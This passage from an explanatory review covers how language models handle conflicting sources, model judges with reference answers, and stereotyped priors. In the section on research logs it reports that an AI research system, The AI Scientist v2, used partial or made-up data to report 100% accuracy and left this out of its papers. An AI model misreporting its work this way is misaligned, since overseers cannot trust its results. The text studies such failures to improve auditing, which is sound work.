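The 74% average combines very different results across topics. In the advertising example, the flaw was a p-value too small for an experiment with only 14 regions, and models found it in at most 23% of cases even when they saw the message alone. This example's effect in the thread therefore mostly reflects the models' lack of knowledge of the relevant statistics.

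The results were better in the customer example than the average suggests. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence. For Claude Opus 4.5, this share was 60% with a method alone, 72% with valid statistics, and 60% with impossible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed much the same pattern. For these three models, the impossible interval barely increased the analyst's share, but it didn't reduce it either.

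The disease example is the strongest evidence that a model can have a skill and not use it. Sonnet 4.5 identified an implausibly high correlation in 97% of cases when it saw the message alone. In the thread, the same correlation raised the source's share of influence from 76% to 88%, more than a valid correlation did (84%).

A similar loss occurred inside two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. The researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish valid from impossible numbers using the models' internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged almost 0.9 when a model read one message, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when it read the whole thread. The information may still have been there in a form the classifiers couldn't detect.

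### Why warnings lowered trust in good statistics too

Telling models to think critically about all sources had almost no effect. Pradhan and Goley next told models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, then gave them a checklist of the exact errors to look for. The table gives the Source Preference Index with no warning, with the instruction to verify, and with the checklist, in that order.

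| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.43, 0.28 | 0.68, 0.63, 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.49, 0.19 | 0.72, 0.55, 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.37, 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.43, 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24, 0.20, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.20, 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65, 0.46, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.55, 0.81 |

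Every model trusted valid statistics less when instructed to verify. This is probably because the instruction suggests that something is wrong, and a model that responds by criticising every message it reviews will also find fault with valid statistics.

Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the warnings produced blanket scepticism rather than discernment seems too strong. With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. For GPT-5.4, it grew from 0.10 to 0.28 while trust in valid statistics hardly fell. However, the checklist had a real downside for Opus and Sonnet, and writing one like it requires knowing which errors to expect.

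### Official sources and repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied which kinds of sources language models prefer when two conflicting claims are equally plausible. (This is a different Schuster from the one who tested FEVER.) They invented people, buildings and organisations so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Each of 13 open models saw two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and chose between the two answers.

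Adding a source to each table changed the probabilities of the two answers. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals or social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

These clear preferences are compatible with the near-zero source discernment above because the two experiments tested different things. A model can favour newspapers over strangers and still be poor at telling a careful newspaper from a careless one. In this experiment, the model also had no earlier answer of its own to maintain. Both studies found some preference for popular sources.

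Preferring official sources is often sensible, but it depends on the question. Schuster and colleagues mention an early study in which American readers found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

The preference for government sources was also easy to overturn. When two social media users gave the same answer in separate, identical tables, every model sided with them against the government agency. The researchers compared three ways of presenting the additional support:

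| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30 points |

Most of the effect came from repeating the text. Printing one person's table twice moved the models almost as much as printing tables from two people, although a second copy adds no evidence. The models changed little when two users' names appeared above one table, even though two users who had found the fact independently would deserve some extra weight.

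Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original order of preference. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They kept an unchanged copy as a teacher and trained the other copy, the student, to minimise:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

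Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers the same, and the second trains it to give those answers even when a table appears twice.

This worked fairly well when combined with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government source contradicted a repeated claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

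The remedy has been tested only on one small model, which picked between two answers without reasoning first. Deleting the duplicate table would have been simpler in that test. Deleting copies safely is harder on the web, where they are often reworded and some similar articles are independent, and it is unclear whether the training would work there.

### Background information about publishers

A checking system can also give a model information about each publisher. Ge and colleagues tested this on 611 claims for which a web search had returned both supporting and opposing pages. Their dataset, CONFACT, includes ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets.

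They tried using the ratings in three ways: to drop pages from unreliable publishers, to rank passages partly by a credibility score, or to put a short description of the publisher beside each passage when the model wrote its answer. With models that answered directly, the descriptions raised accuracy by about one to two percentage points, ranking with the credibility score lowered it by about three points, and dropping pages made almost no difference.

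Ge and colleagues suggest that a credible publisher may not have the most relevant passage, and that a single score loses detail from the full description. Removing poor sources can also remove the context a model needs to recognise a misleading claim.

These accuracy figures should all be compared with the base rate. Of the 611 claims, 486 were false, so a program that rejected every claim would be right 79.5% of the time. A majority vote over the passages reached about 80% accuracy by rejecting nearly all the true claims along with the false ones. The best methods that used publisher descriptions had similar accuracy but were much better at recognising true claims.

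If a source has no published rating, a developer may ask a model to rate it. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of 2,302 news outlets with NewsGuard's. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also gave an unreliable rating to 33% of the outlets NewsGuard rated reliable.

All three models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. This could be political bias. It could also happen if more of the right-leaning outlets had only just passed NewsGuard's threshold, which the comparison did not control for.

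The models did nearly as well with only an outlet's web address as with its homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 with the address and 0.85 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Their ratings therefore seem to depend heavily on the outlet's reputation in their training data, which helps little with a new or little-known site.

People can also misjudge sources by their appearance. Among the misleading sources in CONFACT that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable, human annotators judged 69.8% to be trustworthy.

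### Hearsay and fields of expertise

Sometimes the only information a model has about a claim's source is that someone else said it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) had models estimate how likely a statement about an everyday scene was, then gave them one new piece of information. For example, a person who sees wet ground and umbrellas may infer that it has rained, then become less sure after learning of a water-splashing festival nearby. The new information began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

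Directly stated information shifted the estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The "someone said" wording reduced this shift by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 model set-ups. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, the shift fell from 25.3 points to about 20.

Some discount for an unnamed source is reasonable, but the data don't show how large it should be. In several set-ups, including gpt-6.1-sol, the hearsay wording also led to more movements in the wrong direction. A simple discount can't explain these, because even weak evidence that it rained shouldn't make rain seem less likely.

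A source's field also matters. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six models rate deliberately meaningless statements in New Age language, attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the physicist more credible, but the models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models mostly switched to the physicist. The new versions were also meaningless, so the models were apparently responding to how well the speaker matched the wording.

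In another experiment, two villagers forecast the level of a river. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Both then endorsed explanations of local events, for example that goat pens or burial-ground spirits were causing a summer fever. Five of the six models gave a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more credence when the better forecaster endorsed it. For explanations involving spirits, the difference was at most 6 points.

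This use of a track record is defensible because forecasting rivers well is little evidence of knowing about spirits. Part of the gap arose because the models assigned almost no probability to spirits from the start. When Guan set the story in a world where spirits exist, the gap disappeared in Qwen3.5 but remained in the other four models.

Guan also found that when an expert admitted that the mechanism behind a belief was a mystery, models playing particular survey participants lost confidence in the belief if it was scientific, but hardly any if it was religious. The real participants had lost confidence in both kinds of belief.

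### Which models the studies tested

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, mini versions of the last three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 |
| Pradhan and Goley | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 Think |
| Schuster and colleagues | 13 versions of Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Gemma 3 |
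| Ge and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Mistral, with an additional test of GPT-4o |
| Loru and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Jhang | 15 set-ups, including gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5, gemini-3.8-flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B |
| Guan | Claude Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama 3.3 70B |

Jhang's study used the newest models, but it tested the effects of a report's wording and of asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. None of these studies tested whether those models can tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones, or how they handle repeated text or impossible statistics. Newer models may do better, but source discernment did not improve in models up to GPT-5, which is a reason to test them before assuming so.

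### Four steps for conflicting sources

These results suggest splitting the work into steps with separate prompts, but none of the studies tested the whole sequence.

1. **Rate the sources before reading their claims.** In a separate conversation, give the model each source's name and the subject, but not what the source says about it. Use a record of past accuracy on similar questions if one exists. If the model doesn't know a source, record that as unknown rather than unreliable.
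2. **Merge the copies.** Put articles that share an origin into one entry and list the publishers beside it. Shared quotations, figures and mistakes can help to identify copies that somebody has reworded. Keep independent reports separate.
3. **Check the numbers separately.** Give the model one source's figures at a time and ask for a specific calculation, such as the expected width of a confidence interval. It is best to run the calculation as a program, because a general request for criticism will produce complaints about good figures too.
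4. **Weigh what is left.** Give the model the merged entries with their ratings and the results of the calculations. Keep weak sources in the list with a label, and allow the answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a bridge repair went over budget, and three blogs deny it. A checker starts at even odds and gives the newspaper's report a likelihood ratio of 8 and each blog's denial a ratio of 2 in the other direction. If the checker treats the blogs as independent, the odds are 8 / (2 × 2 × 2), or 1 to 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

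The checker then finds that two of the blogs copied the third, so the three count as one source. The odds become 8 to 2, a probability of 80%. A short program then shows that the costs in the newspaper's article don't add up to its total. The checker lowers the newspaper's ratio, which was 8, to 3, so the odds are now 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. At that point, it would be better to look for the council's accounts than to ask the model for a firmer verdict.

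## Using a model to judge answers and research

When sources disagree, a checker can compare their names and track records. A model judge often has only the answer it is judging, but developers can also give it a trusted answer, the source documents, or a record of how somebody produced the work.

### How a model judge works

The developer sends the judge a prompt with the question, the answer to grade, and a rubric that describes a good answer. The prompt may also include a reference answer that the developer trusts. In single grading, the judge gives one answer a score or a label such as "correct". In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers. To limit position bias, careful developers run each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

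A rubric can reward an answer for sounding right. The prompt printed in *TrustJudge* (2025) includes no reference and asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Suppose a judge marks each of these out of five and adds the marks. A correct but plain answer that gets 5 for accuracy and 3 for everything else scores 20. A wrong answer that gets 1 for accuracy and 4 for everything else ranks higher, with 21.

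The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) is stricter. The judge must not rely on outside knowledge and may mark a response correct only if its final answer means the same as the reference.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

A judge that assesses only accuracy still needs some way to recognise a correct answer. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers. In one, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The total of $21,000 covers 24 months, nine of which fall in 2023, so her expense for that year is $7,875. An answer of $3,000, the cash she paid in 2023, could look plausible, and a judge that would make the same mistake would have no basis for rejecting it.

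The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the human graders reached no clear verdict.

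They measured agreement between the judges and the human graders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The table gives kappa for three of the judges in pairwise grading.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
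|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

When a judge fails on a question, the main problem seems to be that it doesn't know the answer, rather than that the question is harder to grade. Giving the judge a human reference restored most of the agreement. Asking GPT-4o to write its own reference made things worse on these questions, probably because it then graded other answers against its own mistake.

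These judges are old by late 2026 standards, and a newer model could answer many of the questions unaided. But developers also use judges to grade new models on very hard questions, which the judge may not be able to answer either.

A reference answer has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. With references that people had edited to be wrong, it was 0.21, lower than the 0.46 with no reference. Bad references also occur in practice, as 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references for the added questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

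### When the source document works better than a reference

Some tasks, such as summarizing news, have many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a model judge on FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people have marked the errors. The test used balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on sound items and on faulty ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.565 with the summary alone, 0.769 with the original article, and 0.552 with only a reference summary. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge wrongly marked sentences containing such facts as errors.

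The results were different on questions with one correct answer. The judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background text, and 0.919 with the reference answer. A developer should therefore supply the reference answer when there is one right answer, and the source document when the task is to report what the document contains.

For open-ended tasks, a good reference answer can still help a judge somewhat. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared grading methods across 11 judges and five datasets. One method that used references reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for a standard prompt without them. Other prompts that used references gained only about two points, so the benefit also depends on how the prompt tells the judge to use the reference.

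A judge can also apply a reference too strictly. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with human graders on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. It accepted about 3% of the answers the graders had marked wrong, but rejected 15% of those they had marked right. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were accurate but less detailed than the reference.

### When the judge overrules the reference

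A judge may ignore a reference answer that conflicts with what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, they might substitute another goalkeeper or a random person. They wrote one answer to match each reference, then had 13 judges grade both answers against both references. A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever answer matches the reference it was given.

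The table shows accuracy on science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. The biggest drop came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference. When the researchers used the judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, accuracy hardly fell, which is good evidence that the failures were caused by conflict between the false reference and the judge's knowledge.

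Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the problem. Their comparison of smaller and larger models from the same family fits that conclusion, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. For GPT-4o, a firmer instruction reduced the drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2.

The substituted references were all false, so a judge that overruled one disobeyed its instructions but was factually right. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule a deliberately wrong reference and grade the answer correctly. Overruling a correct reference is the more serious failure, and it could happen when a fact has changed since the judge's training. Lee's experiment doesn't measure how often judges overrule correct references.

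In ordinary use, it may be rare for a judge to rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference. A hand check of 30 verdicts in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found one such error. The question was ambiguous, and the answer was correct on another reading. With only 30 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 17%.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a case where the judge's decision is easier to defend. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being judged agreed, but it repeated a doctored passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the answer with the reference. Separate scores for agreement and safety would have avoided the conflict.

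Whether a judge model should defer to reference answers depends on how accurate they are. Suppose the judge's own answers are right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those in the references. If 99% of the references are right, then when the two disagree and one of them is right, the reference is right 92% of the time. If only 60% of the references are right, that figure falls to 14%. It is therefore best to verify the references, tell the judge to follow them, and have it report any conflict separately so a person can check it.

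### Logs as the provenance of a result

A research paper may have no reference answer, because nobody knew the result beforehand. The provenance of the paper's claim is the record of which data the researchers used, which code they ran, and which results they discarded.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. In one experiment, they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a sound method should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. The researchers found that it had sometimes used only part of the data or made up its own, and that its papers did not always mention this. When a paper left this out, a reader with only the paper could not have known which data produced the score.

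The researchers then tested whether a model could detect four kinds of fault. For each kind, they collected 200 projects, half of them with the fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash audited every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| Fault | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
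| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing performance measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44.3% of the sound ones when it saw only the paper. Its warning had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. With logs and code, it flagged 78.3% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones, a ratio of 2.6. If one project in ten has a given fault, such a warning raises the probability from 10% to about 22%, which is a good reason to investigate the project but not to reject it.

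The researchers had to add leaked test data and misused measures by editing the code and logs, and these artificial faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A newer auditor would probably catch more of the errors visible in the paper, but no auditor can find a discarded experiment in a paper that leaves it out.

The editing also shows that a log can be false. A log is better evidence if the software writes it automatically and someone other than the author stores it. Rerunning the code is better still, because the auditor sees the result directly.

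### What text alone cannot settle

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell grounded answers from plausible inventions. They checked their proofs by computer, so the main question is whether their assumptions fit real systems.

Mason and Anand begin with a model that answers from the question alone. Suppose somebody asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should give the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. They assume that the model gives each response with the same probability in both cases, and they allow an error rate of at most ε. The model would then have to give the conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and also decline with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities add up to at least 2(1 −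 ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no such model can exist.

One objection is that the study's existence could affect the model's training data, and so its answers. The assumption that it has no such effect fits best when the training data contains no trace of the answer either way, as with Maduro's capture.

The next part of the argument is about how a supervisor could train a model to be honest when the model can use retrieved documents. The supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking on each response. If an answer needs more checking than that, the supervisor sees the same text whether the answer is grounded or invented, and has to give it the same reward. Rewards for that answer therefore can't teach the model when to give it and when to decline. Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on.

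This result doesn't apply to answers that are practical for the supervisor to check, or to a second judge who goes back to the original documents. It also seems to understate what a model could learn from easier cases. A model that learned to decline whenever documents that were easy to check offered no support might also decline when the documents were hard to check.

The text itself also provides some evidence of whether an answer was invented. In Mason and Anand's own tests, invented answers tended to be longer, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.63. This means that a randomly chosen invented answer would be longer than a randomly chosen grounded one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' stated confidence was misleading because it was higher when they invented answers.

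Mason and Anand propose that AI companies also release signals from inside the model. One is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about each next word:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Entropy, calculated from the probability of each possible next word, had an AUC of 0.757 in tests of four small models on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The researchers used length or entropy to choose which answers to check, and replaced any invented answers with a refusal. Accuracy was 75.8% without checks. Checking 30% of the answers raised it to 87.6% when they chose by length and 90.2% when they chose by entropy. Checking a random 30% would have raised it to about 83%, assuming every check fixed any error it found.

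Entropy failed to identify invented citations because the models wrote them more confidently than real ones. It measures the model's certainty, not a claim's provenance. Linking each claim to the retrieved document behind it is more useful because the checker can open the document. Accuracy rose to 91.8% when Mason and Anand combined entropy with a search to check that the cited works existed.

### Citations are claims too

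Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, makes a related argument about human readers. Someone who hears a claim from a person can ask what the speaker knows, what the speaker might gain, and who told the speaker. A plain chatbot answer provides almost none of this information, so readers may rely on its confident style instead.

Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks why a ball bounces lower each time. The chatbot replies that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, which dissipates some of its energy. The terminology is right, but gravity returns that energy on the way down. The ball loses energy mainly when it deforms against the floor. A student who doesn't know this can't detect the mistake by reading the answer more closely.

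Researchers can measure how often a model is right on similar questions, so there is some information about the source of its answers. But one can learn little from an average about where a particular answer came from. Citations can supply some of the missing provenance, though Kubsch points out that an invented reference looks just like a real one. He cites Ghareeb and colleagues, who checked research proposals that a leading model wrote without access to the literature and found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated.

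Checking a citation involves several questions. Does the work exist, with that author, title and year? Does it contain the claim? Does it support the claim as strongly as the answer suggests? And did its author observe the fact, or copy it from somewhere else?

A few random checks can reveal widespread fabrication. If 44.5% of the references in a long list are fake, checking three at random has about an 83% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 20 is fake, the chance is 14%. A reader who relies on a particular claim should therefore open its citation.

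### Judging an answer in four steps

1. Give the judge a verified reference answer, or the source document if several answers could be right. If neither exists, ask for "cannot determine" when the judge has no adequate basis for a verdict.
2. Open every citation that supports a claim that matters, and give the judge the relevant passage instead of just the reference.
3. Rerun calculations and code where possible. For research, also ask for the logs of all the experiments, including the ones the paper leaves out.
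4. Score accuracy and presentation separately, and don't let a high mark for presentation make up for a factual error. Leave out personal details about the author, since even a stated race can change a score.

In the telephone lease example, the judge would compare the answer with $7,875, and a short program could confirm that figure. An answer of $3,000 would fail on accuracy, even if it got full marks for clarity.

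### When a plausibility judgement is enough

A judge without a reference is useful when a mistake would do little harm or somebody will check the work later. A writer can ask it which of five drafts is easiest to follow, because that question is about the text itself. A developer can use it to discard answers that don't address the question. The judge can also grade simple factual answers if the developer has first confirmed that it answers similar questions correctly.

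Plausibility can also help to decide what to check first. An editor with 200 claims and time to check 40 might start with those that seem least likely to be true and would do the most harm if wrong. But this would put the most convincing fabrications at the bottom of the list, so it would be sensible to keep perhaps ten of the 40 checks for claims chosen at random.

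## When a judgement of plausibility is a stereotype

In the example of the chief executive's resignation, a trade journalist's report had a likelihood ratio of 95 and raised the probability from 2% to 66%. Suppose she reports a similar rumour about an executive from a country the checker associates with people who never give up power willingly. Because of this belief, the checker sets the prior at 0.2%, or odds of 1 to 499. The same report now raises the odds only to 95 to 499, a probability of 16%.

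The evidence is equally good in both cases, but a checker who accepts claims above 50% would accept one rumour and reject the other. The difference comes entirely from the belief that such rumours are about ten times less likely to be true of this group, and the calculation is the same whether that belief was measured or assumed. If somebody has counted the rumours and found this, the lower prior is a base rate, and the checker has good reason to use it. If the checker has just assumed it, it is a stereotype, a generalisation about a social group that people apply to its members with little regard to its accuracy or the case at hand.

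### Five tests for a lower prior

1. **Did anybody measure it?** A base rate comes from a set of cases in which somebody found out what was true. A general impression doesn't count, and neither does a percentage that a language model produces without a source.
2. **Did they look equally hard at every group?** If inspectors visit one district ten times as often as another, they will find more offences there even if the true rates are the same.
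3. **Does the class fit the case?** Everyone belongs to many classes at once. How often people from a country resign from any job is little help with a rumour about a chief executive under investigation for fraud.
4. **Can evidence about the case override it?** A second, independent report with a ratio of 95 should raise the 16% to 95%. If the checker responds by distrusting the second journalist too, no amount of evidence will be enough.
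5. **Has the checker counted it already?** Suppose the journalist comes from the same country, and the checker cuts her ratio from 95 to 9.5 because of the same belief about its people. The probability falls from 16% to 2%, although the checker has learned nothing new.

A prior that fails one of these tests may still happen to be right. The checker should go back to the rate for the wider class, here 2%, and see whether this changes the verdict. If it does, as it does here, the checker needs more evidence about the case.

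### How missing reports create a false base rate

A number can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a labour inspectorate keeps records on 1,000 permanent workers and 1,000 migrant workers whose visas depend on their employers. Employers have underpaid 100 people in each group. Of those underpaid, 60 permanent workers complain but only six migrants do, because the other migrants are afraid of losing their visas. The inspectorate investigates and confirms all 66 complaints.

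Its records now show underpayment rates of 6% and 0.6%. Somebody then uses these rates as priors in a system that checks individual cases. In each case, the worker's timesheet doesn't match the payslip, and this mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 20.

| | Permanent workers | Migrant workers |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of underpayment | 10% | 10% |
| Rate in the records | 6% | 0.6% |
| Probability using the true rate | 69% | 69% |
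| Probability using the records | 56% | 11% |

If the inspectorate investigates only cases above 50%, it will stop investigating migrants' cases like these. It will then confirm fewer of them, and next year's records will make underpayment of migrants look even rarer.

The records also fail the third test when the system is judging a complaint, because the relevant base rate is the share of complaints that are true, rather than the share of workers who are underpaid. Suppose nine permanent workers complain by mistake, so that 60 of their 69 complaints, or 87%, are true. If fear discourages mistaken complaints by migrants as much as correct ones, the share for migrants is also 87%. But if nine migrants still complain by mistake, only six of their 15 complaints, or 40%, are true. The inspectorate can't tell from the totals which of these is happening. To find out, it would have to investigate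 a random sample of complaints from each group, equally thoroughly.

### Doubting the speaker and doubting the story

In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the title phrase for cases where prejudice makes a hearer believe somebody less than they otherwise would. In her example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her boyfriend Dickie. Dickie's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts."

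According to Fricker, a hearer who dismisses someone in this way may miss the truth, and also wrongs the speaker as somebody who knows things. The hearer need not be malicious, and Dickie's father may even have meant to be kind.

Fricker thinks hearers need generalisations about groups as shortcuts when they judge a stranger's credibility, and that some are entirely proper. An honest mistake about a speaker is not testimonial injustice, because it doesn't come from prejudice. The injustice is therefore hard to identify in a single case, since a prejudiced hearer and an honestly mistaken one may give the same verdict.

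According to Bolinger's *#BelieveWomen and the Ethics of Belief*, Fricker's remedy is for hearers to raise their trust enough to cancel out the prejudice. But it is hard to know how much to raise it, and a hearer who raises it too far will give the speaker more credibility than the evidence supports.

Prejudice may also make a story seem unlikely to a hearer who has nothing against the speaker. Tuerkheimer (2017), in *Incredible Women*, argues that the law's old suspicion of women who report rape has moved from formal rules into informal practice. *Incredible Women* describes how police and others discount these reports in two ways, by treating the woman as less trustworthy and by treating her account as less plausible.

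Tuerkheimer connects the discount to plausibility with what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, where people lack the concepts to understand an experience because those who had it were excluded from shaping shared ideas. A juror who thinks that rape always involves a violent stranger will find most true accounts of rape surprising. In *Victim, Reconstructed*, Tuerkheimer (2024) points out that courts tell jurors to use their common sense, which may include myths about how a victim behaves. Expert witnesses could correct these myths, but she objects that they have mostly relied on "rape trauma syndrome", which treats normal behaviour as an illness.

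Hiding the speaker's identity removes only some of this prejudice. Bolinger cites Emmalon Davis's idea of content-based testimonial injustice, in which people dismiss a topic because they associate it with a group they are prejudiced against. People could dismiss an anonymous account of sexual harassment for this reason.

### When the two doubts reinforce each other

Karen Jones thought hearers should judge the speaker and the story separately. Under her Independence Rule, hearers must not trust a speaker less on that occasion because the story is implausible, or find the story less plausible because they distrust the speaker. She wanted to prevent what she called runaway reductions in credibility, in which a hearer who distrusts a speaker looks for inconsistencies, finds some, trusts the speaker even less, and then finds the story still harder to believe.

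Jones thought this had happened to Fauziya Kassindja, the asylum seeker from Togo. The judge was surprised that two strangers had helped her, counted it against her that she didn't know where her mother was, and doubted that genital mutilation was much of a threat because she had avoided it so far. Only the last point had any bearing on her claim, and Jones argued that none of the three would make her seem untrustworthy to a hearer who didn't already distrust her.

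Tilton agrees about the danger but thinks the rule is too strict. If a stranger claims to be a sewer rat in disguise, a hearer may reasonably trust her less because of it. Tilton proposes three limits instead:

- Distrust should stay within the subject. Somebody who denies climate change can still be trusted about what she had for lunch.
- The initial judgement has to be reasonable.
- Neither judgement should settle the other, so the hearer still has to investigate both.

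Tilton's position fits Bayes' rule better than Jones's does, because an implausible claim is some evidence about its source. The runaway process is the mistake of counting the same doubt over and over. Jones's rule is easier to follow, though, and a checker who can't calculate the proper adjustment might do better with it.

Tilton's main example is the 2016 trial of Jian Ghomeshi, a Canadian radio host acquitted of sexual assault. One complainant did not at first tell the police that she had kissed him before and after the alleged assault, and explained that she had thought only the assault was relevant. The judge found the omission unbelievable and speculated that her work as an advocate for victims might explain her conduct. In Tilton's view, he decided whether she was honest based on the supposed implausibility of her behaviour.

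This criticism of his reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show that the acquittal was wrong. A criminal court has to acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, even if it thinks the accused is probably guilty. Tilton also objects to using messages between the complainants as evidence of collusion. But contact between honest witnesses can still make their accounts less independent, so a court could give their agreement less weight without distrusting any of them.

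### When an accusation is too easy to believe

Tilton argues that prejudice can also make an accusation too credible. Some myths about rape play it down, and others present it as something only monsters do. A hearer who believes that all rapists are monsters will acquit anyone who seems normal. The same belief endangers people the hearer already sees as monstrous, because accusations against them are too easily believed.

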